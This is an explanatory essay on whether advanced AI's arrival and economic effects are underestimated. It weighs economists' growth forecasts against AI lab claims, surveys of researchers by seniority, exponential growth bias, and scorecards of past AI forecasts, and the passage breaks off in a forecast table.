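# Is the scale of advanced AI underestimated, and how seriously should its arrival be taken?

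## What does it mean to say that advanced AI is underestimated?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems that do things that used to take human thought, such as translating a text or writing a program. For most of its history, the field produced specialised tools. It has since turned to large general models, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can do many kinds of tasks. The best known, ChatGPT, appeared in November 2022. The leading companies aim to go well beyond these models and build advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work that people do, or more.

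People disagree about when advanced AI will arrive and how large its effects will be. Some think nearly everybody expects too little. They have often watched the field for a decade or so, and they direct the complaint at those who joined later, the general public, economists and governments. Nobody can check the claim in that form, because it gives no date or quantity and confuses being wrong about the future with failing to prepare for it.

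Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary enough that two forecasters who both predict AGI in 2030 may have different systems in mind. Superintelligence is more advanced than AGI. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes it as AI that far exceeds the most capable people in almost every kind of mental work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects instead of its abilities, and covers any AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that only did scientific research might therefore be transformative without being general, while an AGI that regulators kept out of use would not be transformative.

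A timeline is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a useful one includes a probability. Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has given recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

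At the end of 2026, AI is furthest along in software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, rates current systems above the vast majority of the world's software engineers. Agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, do much of the work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) counted six hours of interactive agent work for every hour that Anthropic employees worked by August. They also found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Outside the software companies, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to run laboratory equipment remotely, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. However, in May Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI had not fully taken over any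 job that existed in 2022, "not even translator".

### Clark's lecture in Bangkok

Clark argued that AI is underestimated when he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture on 17 October 2026, speaking to economists, bankers and policymakers at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. He told them that AI was on course to bring "even more change than what we are expecting" and that the singularity had begun. He took the idea of the singularity from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge's reasoning was that minds greater than human ones would drive progress and build their own successors at ever shorter intervals.

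Clark based his argument on how AI could change scientific research. For half a century, he said, most countries have employed more and more researchers while the productivity of research fell. AI now does parts of that work, especially programming, and he expects it to do the same in science and robotics. If it does, inventions should come faster, including the rare kind that creates whole industries, as the internet did. Clark said one of Anthropic's internal economic models projects that US output will rise from just over $30 trillion today to $44 trillion by 2030, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026). He granted that this "sounds very outlandish".

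Testing a claim that change will exceed expectations requires knowing what people expect. The best record for Clark's audience is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the US economy to be growing at 2.5% a year in 2030. Clark's figure requires growth of about 10% a year for four years, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026). At 2.5% a year, the same total growth would take about fifteen years.

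The national accounts will settle this disagreement by the end of the decade, because it involves a date and a quantity, unlike the claim of "more change than we expect". The two sides are less directly opposed than they look, though. EconoTimes describes the $44 trillion as an outcome under favourable conditions, and the economists answered before most of the advances that Clark cited.

### Direction, speed and scale

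Williams describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view common among people who work on AI and its safety. They think AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and that this feedback will dramatically speed up progress. They expect this to lead quickly to superintelligence, which will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

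Williams points out that each part of the statement combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. For example, the claim that AI will do a growing share of AI research is about direction, and the agent hours at Anthropic suggest that this shift has started. The claim that AI will do most of the research within a few years is about speed. Scale is the size of the resulting boost, since a feedback loop might make progress ten times faster or only a little faster. The same distinctions apply to the rest of the statement. Machines could surpass the best people at most tasks by 2029 or by 2060, and by a wide or narrow margin.

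People arguing about AI often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is strong evidence that machines can do intellectual work at the highest level, but it doesn't tell us how long a hospital will take to reorganise itself around them.

It is coherent to accept where AI is heading but doubt how fast it will get there, and many informed people do. The surveyed economists gave a combined probability of 61% to two scenarios in which AI in 2030 goes well past what existed when they answered. Even the milder one includes semi-autonomous research laboratories, AI that completes coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots that do basic household chores. Yet the same economists expected growth to stay close to trend. Their written reasons included the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity,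 sectors where human labour would remain a bottleneck, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that Thompson discusses, similarly argues that AI will be important and disruptive, but in familiar ways, like electricity, the car and the internet. Williams leans towards the sceptics, but holds that their strongest arguments give no reason to doubt where AI is heading.

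The economists in the survey gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers, acts at the level of a highly competent chief executive, and runs robots that do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. Asked to assume that scenario, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5%. For growth in 2050 in the same scenario, their 80% range (the range they thought 80% likely to contain the true figure) reached only 7%. Persuading these economists that AI will advance as fast as Clark thinks would therefore raise their growth forecast by about one percentage point. They disagree with Clark mostly about how much AI's capabilities would affect the economy, and further benchmark results won't do much to resolve that disagreement.

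### What the growth rates would mean

People underestimate the effect of growth rates because they read them as small numbers and overlook compounding. An economy growing at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 35 years at 2% growth, about the span of a working life, and 2.6 years at 30%.

An economy that grows 2% a year becomes 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2, times as large over a century. At an annual growth rate of *g*, the same gain takes ln 7.2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about seven and a half years at 30%.

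| Growth a year | Economy doubles in | Time for a century's growth at 2% | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 100 years | A usual medium-run baseline for the US |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 80 years | Economists' median forecast |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 58 years | Economists' median, if AI progress is rapid |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 21 years | Implied by Clark's $44 trillion |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 7.5 years | Illustration of explosive growth |

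At 30% annual growth, a law that took three years to draft and pass would come into force in an economy more than twice as large as when drafting began. By the time a child starting school reached her early teens, the economy would have grown as much as it ordinarily does in a hundred years. Williams mentions one forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade. If output kept pace with technology, it would grow about 22% a year. For comparison, the last ten-year period in which the US economy grew by more than 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001.

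So "transformation" can mean very different futures. Annual growth of 3.5% would mean decades of growth at about the pace of the 1990s, a fine result for any ordinary technology. If growth reached 30%, pensions, school curricula and planning permissions would all stop making sense in their present form. Output is also an imperfect measure of AI's effects, since a catastrophe caused by AI would not show up as growth. Some of the survey's most bullish respondents doubted that US GDP would even be a relevant measure by then.

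### Forecasting too little, and doing too little

A person can underestimate advanced AI by forecasting too little change, or by forecasting great change but acting as if little will change. Evidence about AI progress can correct a low forecast, but it won't help a minister who already expects upheaval by 2030 and has made no plans for it.

Newcomers to the field are mostly accused of expecting too little from AI. *We're Still Underestimating What AI Really Means* (2025), an essay by someone who has followed AI since 2015, comes close to making this accusation outright. The writer complains that most people see AI as another wave of technology, the next platform after mobile phones, and a chance to found another start-up. The essay conveys this frustration well, but it gives no dates or probabilities, so it can't show that anyone's forecast is wrong.

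*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) put mostly the same questions to US adults and to Anthropic's staff. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would by then be able to do at least 80% of their current job. These results don't show which group is mistaken. The staff see the newest systems first, but they also chose to work at a company founded on high expectations for AI.

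Experts and the public gave similar forecasts in a Forecasting Research Institute survey from the spring of 2026. About 80% of the AI experts expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026, as did about 80% of the economists, the superforecasters and the public (Pethokoukis, 2026, *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*).

The public's expectations may not be consistent. Anthropic's researchers fed each person's answers about AI into an economic model, which gave median US growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, according to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). When the economists' survey asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.5%, the same as for every other group surveyed, according to the abstract of the working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The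 comparison is rough because different people were answering different questions. Perhaps many people haven't worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy. Or perhaps they expect delays and obstacles that Anthropic's model leaves out, which is roughly the economists' own defence.

A narrower complaint about economists is that they predict capable AI but underestimate its effect. Few economists are complacent, however. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates declared that "we must act now" to understand what AI will do to work, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'We are driving in the fog'*.

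The usual charge against officials is inaction. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, who disagreed about most things but almost all thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI. Clark suspects that officials' forecasts are also too low. In *Bangkok*, an interview for the IMF's magazine *F&D*, Bhatt asked him what policymakers were most likely to underestimate. He named AI's effect on prices, which its build-out has already raised for computers and memory chips, and added that the technology could spread unusually fast.

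The two failings are hard to tell apart from outside, because a government that expects little from AI may do nothing, and so may one that expects much but can't agree on a response. To judge a government's inaction, one first has to ask what it expects. The economists' survey gives a small example of what such questions can reveal. Nearly 72% of the economists favoured a programme to retrain workers whose jobs AI puts at risk, and they thought it would help, but they put the chance that the government would adopt it at 10%.

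## Do people who come to AI late underrate it, and why might they?

People who complain that newcomers expect too little of AI are claiming both that newcomers expect less than veterans do and that the veterans are right. A survey could check the first claim today, but finding a gap wouldn't show whether the veterans are right, which only time can settle.

### Expectations by years in the field

There is little evidence that newcomers expect less of AI. The most direct comes from a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Neither seniority, counted in years since starting a PhD, nor the number of citations to a researcher's work predicted their answer. Answers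 did differ by where researchers took their first degree. Those who studied in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those who studied in North America expected them in 74.

If anything, the seniority estimate weighs against the claim that latecomers underrate AI. Timelines were about 10% longer for each standard deviation of seniority (a measure of how much researchers vary in seniority). But the margin of error runs from roughly 15% shorter to 40% longer, so there could still be a moderate gap in either direction.

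*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey of 296 researchers, conducted in 2019. Again, timelines had no significant link with the years since a researcher's degree, or with familiarity with AI safety. The wording of the question mattered much more. Some researchers were asked how many years it would take for the chance of human-level AI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their timelines were 57% shorter than those of researchers asked for the chance after a set number of years. A difference between newcomers and veterans would have to be large to be noticeable beside an effect of that size.

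Both surveys took place before ChatGPT, so we can learn little from them about people who came to AI because of it. Half of the 2016 respondents had careers of six years or less, but any who stayed in the field would count as veterans today.

A more recent survey gives the complaint only weak support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk and ideas from AI safety, and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with those ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That might help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern could lead to familiarity rather than the reverse. Familiarity is also a poor measure of how long someone has worked in the field, since a newcomer can read the main safety papers in a month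 and a researcher can work on AI for twenty years without reading any.

### Why people joined

If later entrants do expect less from AI than early ones, the simplest explanation is that they came for different reasons. Fifteen years ago, working on advanced AI meant joining an obscure field with few jobs and a good chance of ridicule, and the people who did it anyway mostly expected AI to have vast effects. Later entrants could join without any opinion about superintelligence, to get a well-paid job, build a product, or work on harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and biased hiring software.

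This explanation can produce a large gap even if the early entrants knew nothing that others didn't. Suppose one person in ten expects AI to transform the world. If only those people join in the early years, and everybody is equally likely to join later, then all the early entrants will expect transformation but only a tenth of the later ones will. The gap would be the same even if AI went on to disappoint everyone. People who lose faith in the technology also tend to leave the field, which removes them from any sample of veterans and widens the gap.

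Early entrants may be right despite this selection effect, since they may have joined because they noticed something that others missed. But neither their high expectations nor how long they have held them is evidence that they did. A record of specific forecasts that came true more often than other people's would be evidence, but veteran forecasters often guessed too low as well.

Long exposure to a group can also change beliefs without adding knowledge. A commenter on *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, a personal account on the forum LessWrong, described an acquaintance who disliked advertising but gradually warmed to it after taking a job at Google. No new argument had persuaded them, and the effect wore off after they left. Ten years among colleagues who expect superintelligence might change someone's beliefs in the same way.

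The account is by a late entrant who doesn't fit the complaint. The writer had planned since 2015 to work on AI and left a cybersecurity job in autumn 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. By then the field was crowded, and safety organisations that turned the writer down usually reported between 400 and 700 applications for each job. The writer regards the work as more important than anything else on offer, and regrets only having come too late to do it in peace. A single case can't show what most newcomers think, but it does show that when somebody joined can be a bad guide to why they joined. Many of the other applicants presumably expected a lot of AI too. The complaint may fit people who came to the AI industry better than people who came to AI safety.

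### Judging AI by current tools

Someone whose first experience of AI was a chatbot will probably imagine advanced AI as a better chatbot, and may mistake the chatbot's errors for permanent limits. This is perhaps the most common explanation of what newcomers get wrong, though the clearest examples of such reasoning come from people with long experience of AI.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and has taught machine learning to a very large online audience, tells newcomers not to expect AGI soon. In his letter *Don't Believe The Hype!*, he describes an email from an 18-year-old who feared that AI would leave him no meaningful work by the time he graduated. Ng reassured him that people would have plenty to do for decades. He writes that AI that can do any intellectual task a person can is "decades away or longer", and he calls this the best time ever to join the field.

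Ng's reasons are practical. He wouldn't trust a leading language model on its own to prioritise his calendar, screen CVs or choose his lunch, all of which businesses ask junior staff to do. One of his teams did build a decent CV screener, but only after a lot of customisation. He adds that the models handle text much better than anything else, and that engineers have few good ways to make them learn from repeating a job. He thinks exaggeration does damage by putting young people off learning to code and scaring investors away from companies that build on existing models.

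In Ng's letter, a newcomer expects too much of AI and a veteran corrects him. Ng's advice to the student could be sound even if his timeline is wrong, since learning to build with AI is useful either way. He bases the timeline mainly on what current models can't do, which is weak evidence about what models will do in ten years. His strongest point is about learning on the job, because that ability would matter in almost every occupation, but it doesn't establish how long researchers will need to give models that ability.

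Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised this way of forecasting in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He asked people how many years back they would have to go for one graduate student with current tools to be able to do in a week anything the research community could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier don't notice this progress in their daily work because companies pay them to do whatever is still difficult, so the work feels just as hard every year, however fast the field is moving.

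Yudkowsky supports the point with two misjudgements. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Such cases are easy to find in hindsight, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when an invention really was fifty years off. His examples therefore give no reason to think that AGI is near, but they suggest that an invention can feel about as distant to experts when it is two years away as when it is fifty, so that feeling is an unreliable guide to timing.

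Other veterans expect slow change for different reasons. Andrej Karpathy, an early entrant by most standards, helped found OpenAI in 2015. In an interview that the newsletter Understanding AI discussed in 2025, he said that agents would take a decade to mature and that human-level intelligence would require several more major changes in how models learn. He also expects the economic effects to blend into ordinary growth, as he thinks those of computers did. He finds current agents extremely impressive, so his view hardly comes from ignoring them. Veterans such as Yudkowsky and Karpathy disagree with each other about as much as veterans supposedly disagree with newcomers.

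### Extending a curve as a straight line

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. The psychologist Willem Wagenaar and his colleagues studied it in the 1970s by showing people a few numbers from a growing series and asking them to continue it. Their continuations grew, but far too slowly. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a formula for the error. If the series multiplies by *e*ᵇ at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by about *e*^(β*b*), where β is typically below 0.2.

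If a quantity doubles at every step, a β of 0.2 means people expect it to grow by only 15% a step. After ten steps, they would predict four times its original size, when it would actually be 1,024 times as large.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a problem changes the error. They recruited 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, during the first coronavirus lockdown in March 2020. The students had to imagine a country with 974 infections and no measures to slow the disease. Schonger and Sele split them at random into four groups, asked them not to use calculators, and gave each group a different description of the same growth.

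| What the group learned | What it had to estimate | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases grow 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Cases double every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

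A student who worked out the first day's increase and added it thirty times would have reached about 8,600 cases. The median guess of 15,000 is much closer to that linear estimate than to a million. But when students were asked how long the disease would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was exactly right.

That difference matters for AI because a timeline answers a "when" question. If the result carries over, people may give reasonable dates for a particular milestone and still badly underestimate how much will have changed by 2035. It may not carry over, because Schonger and Sele gave their students the growth rate and a clear unit to count, whereas people watching AI have to work out for themselves what is growing and how fast.

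People also seem to misjudge exponential change less when the numbers fall than when they rise. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series so that people saw shrinking quantities, and the errors became smaller. A chart of the falling cost of doing a task with AI might therefore mislead people less than a chart of rising ability.

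It is doubtful whether experience protects anyone from the bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites studies that found it even in people with an advanced education in mathematics. Schonger and Sele's students underestimated exponential growth even when they knew that other people do. Wagenaar and Timmers found that seeing more points on the curve didn't improve people's extrapolations, which counts against the idea that ten years of watching AI would improve them. People even misjudge growth they have just lived through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers and colleagues asked people to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their answers formed almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7% on average.

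The bias also explains a low forecast only if AI keeps improving exponentially. Most exponential growth eventually slows, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect, so expecting a slowdown is often sensible. People who do the arithmetic correctly can also go wrong if they start with the wrong growth rate. A reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, recalled an example from around 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people concluded that progress would soon have to stall. The doubling actually took roughly six to ten months, which left room for many more years of growth.

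### Forgotten arguments and calm colleagues

When a field grows quickly, many of its members may never have come across ideas that longer-standing members consider settled. If membership doubles every year and nobody leaves, half the members have been there for less than a year and three quarters for less than two. One idea that newcomers to AI may have missed is that a superintelligence would be more than a very good product that companies sell to each other, so asking about its effect on wages misses most of what it could do. Someone who first encounters AI through economics or software may never have had a reason to consider this.

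But a newcomer may also have read the older arguments and rejected them, and some of their assumptions were worth rejecting. In early discussions, people often pictured an AI that would cause disaster by following its instructions too literally. Carlsmith admits that when he first thought about advanced AI, part of him failed to imagine that people would just talk to it and that it would understand them. Someone who started with ChatGPT would not have made that mistake. To find out whether newcomers have missed something valuable, one would have to ask them to state the older arguments and say where they disagree.

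New arrivals also take their cues from the people around them, which is the main subject of Yudkowsky's essay. He begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which students completed a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke even when it made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so they all saw calm faces.

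A fire alarm solves this problem. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It works because everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Every advance will be open to dispute, and people who wait for an undeniable sign will wait until it is too late to prepare. Like the students in the smoke, they will think they are unsure about the danger when they are mostly afraid of embarrassment.

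Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument explains inaction better than it explains low forecasts. It also can't show that there is a fire, because people sit still in a safe room too. He also predicted that talking about AGI as imminent would never become clearly acceptable before it arrived. Clark's lecture in Bangkok suggests that this was at least partly wrong, although people can now say such things without everyone acting on them.

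### Believing something without feeling it

Carlsmith heard about the risk from AI early, in 2013, and later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where researchers studied it. For years he accepted the arguments, but the subject didn't feel real to him. He could picture the burnt cities and poisoned ash of a nuclear war, but when he tried to picture an AI catastrophe, he could come up with only tiny robots. He had expected rapid progress, but part of him was still surprised when the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 appeared.

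Carlsmith describes this as a disagreement between head and gut, in which people still feel that life will go on as normal, whatever they have concluded. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, offered him the comparison of someone in 1935 calling the Second World War "abstract" because it hasn't happened yet. Carlsmith still treats a gut feeling of doubt as a reason to check the argument, but he has come to trust his gut less on AI because he kept being startled by things he already believed.

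If people can tell in advance that some event will change their minds, they should partly change their minds now. The reason is a rule of probability. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, with each weighted by how likely it is:

*p* = *q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Here *q* is the chance of seeing some piece of evidence, *r* is the probability they would assign after seeing it, and *s* is the probability they would assign if they never saw it.

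Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that, within a few years, they will see evidence that raises their probability of transformative AI arriving by 2040 to 60%. Even if they would drop to zero without that evidence, their probability today should be 30%, because half of 60% is 30%. If they would drop only to 10%, it should be 35%. Someone in this position who says 5% has made a mistake. They may be overestimating how likely the evidence is or how much it would persuade them, or their 5% may be too low.

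Carlsmith infers from the same rule that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability of something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. He found that he had broken this limit himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would by then have built the kind of advanced AI that could cause one. These figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if such AI existed. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

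The rule allows people to expect their estimates to move in a particular direction. Carlsmith illustrates this with another example from Grace, in which a passenger is on a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The risk of death is now 8%, and the passenger should expect it to rise, because there is an 80% chance that no sign will appear, which would raise the risk to 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But they can't consistently expect to go from 8% to 50% just because events unfold as they predicted.

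Deferring to one's future self can be a mistake. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. An impressive demonstration of AI could distort people's judgement in the same way. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self's view of AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

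The rule also applies to confident believers. Someone who is 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2040 can assign at most a 20% chance to their confidence ever falling to 50%. If they can easily imagine a few disappointing years lowering it that far, they are too confident now.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would be to ask people who entered the field in different years for the same forecasts at the same time, and score the forecasts later. The questions would need dates and thresholds, and would have to separate what AI can do from its effects on the economy. They should also cover short periods, so that the answers arrive soon. Yudkowsky once put a good question of this kind to a panel of famous AI researchers who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI would not manage within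 two years.

After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a program reached about 70%. The Winograd prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote his essay, but by a much smaller margin than the person who made it probably expected. A few hundred such answers from newcomers and veterans would show whether one group underestimates AI more often than the other.

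To separate insight from selection, researchers would have to ask people why they joined the field and what they expected at the time, and track down those who have since left. They could then pair veterans with newcomers who started with similar expectations. If experience brings insight, the veteran in each pair should tend to forecast more accurately. The comparison should also account for where people studied and where they work, since the earlier surveys found that region could matter far more than seniority. Because of Schonger and Sele's results, some people should estimate dates and others amounts.

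Researchers could also use Carlsmith's rule to check whether people underrate AI without knowing how AI turns out. They could ask people how likely they think transformative AI is by some date, how likely they are to see a particular advance before then, and what probability they would give transformative AI if they saw that advance and if they didn't. Anyone whose current probability is below the average of those two later ones, weighted by the chance of each, is underrating AI by their own standards. If newcomers did this more often than veterans, that would give real support to the complaint that newcomers underrate AI.

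Researchers should also question the same people again after several years, to see how their expectations change with time in the field. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale with 49 researchers from the 2016 survey. In 2016 the group gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2062. Three years later, they gave the same chance by 2076. With so few people, the shift to a later date could be chance.

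## Have forecasts of AI progress been too low or too high?

Several groups have made numerical forecasts of AI progress with dates attached since 2016, and enough of those dates have passed to score the forecasts. Since 2022, forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low, especially those of superforecasters. Company leaders have more often predicted dates that were too early. There is less evidence on forecasts of AI's wider effects, and it is more mixed. Nobody has yet fairly compared newcomers' forecasts with veterans'.

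### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks debated in teams and revised their forecasts, with rewards for accuracy. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the answers to the 38 of 172 questions resolved so far.

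One question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Three more questions asked about AI scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and AI beat expectations on all three. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

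The participants expected too much of green technology, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

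The tournament's organisers found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophic risk later this century, so the results don't show whose long-term views are right.

### What researchers expected

In her 2016 survey, Katja Grace also asked AI researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school history essay or folding laundry. The writer Scott Alexander scored their answers soon after ChatGPT appeared, and reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The researchers had expected the history essay in 2023, which was about right.

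Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, with mostly different researchers, and the forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. Some had already happened before the researchers answered. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT passed five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

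The absence of late milestones means little, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander was scoring in 2023. But eight milestones arrived when researchers had thought there was less than a 10% chance of their coming so soon. If the researchers were well calibrated, that should happen with about three of the 32 milestones.

Alexander suspects that many researchers said "about six years", whatever year it was, to express a sense that a task was hard but possible rather than to estimate a date. That answer looked very accurate for those who gave it in 2016, but badly wrong within months for those who gave it in 2022. The data partly support him. If researchers had kept every milestone equally far away, their dates would have moved six years later between the surveys, but the median shift was three years.

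Researchers shortened their forecasts in response to ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

### Mathematics in 2026

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other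 open problems.

AI progress surprised test-makers too. In December 2024, Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred maths problems at university level and above. The best model solved 2% of them. A mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) a general feeling that models would stay below 5% for years. Models reached 10% to 25% within months. Epoch AI then added a harder tier of 50 problems, each the size of a short research project, and suggested that AI might be unable to solve some of them for decades. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a Google system had solved 23 of the 48 it attempted.

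The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since summer 2025, made closer forecasts than the researchers but still underestimated the pace of progress. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 60% chance that it would by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, and while a quarter gave at least 81%, another quarter gave 30% or less.

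Some people did expect it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon reach this level in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. The collection correctly counts that forecast as false, but OpenAI's announcement came only nine months after the deadline and 28 years before the median researcher's predicted date.

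Mathematicians now disagree about the future of AI in their field. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a 2026 Fields medalist who joined OpenAI to work on safety and expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. Others expect the AI companies to lose interest and the field to return to something like normal. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), also by a mathematician, calls that expectation wishful thinking.

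### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he expected too little progress. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so his forecasts can be compared with those of other panellists.

| Question | Other forecasts | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
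|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
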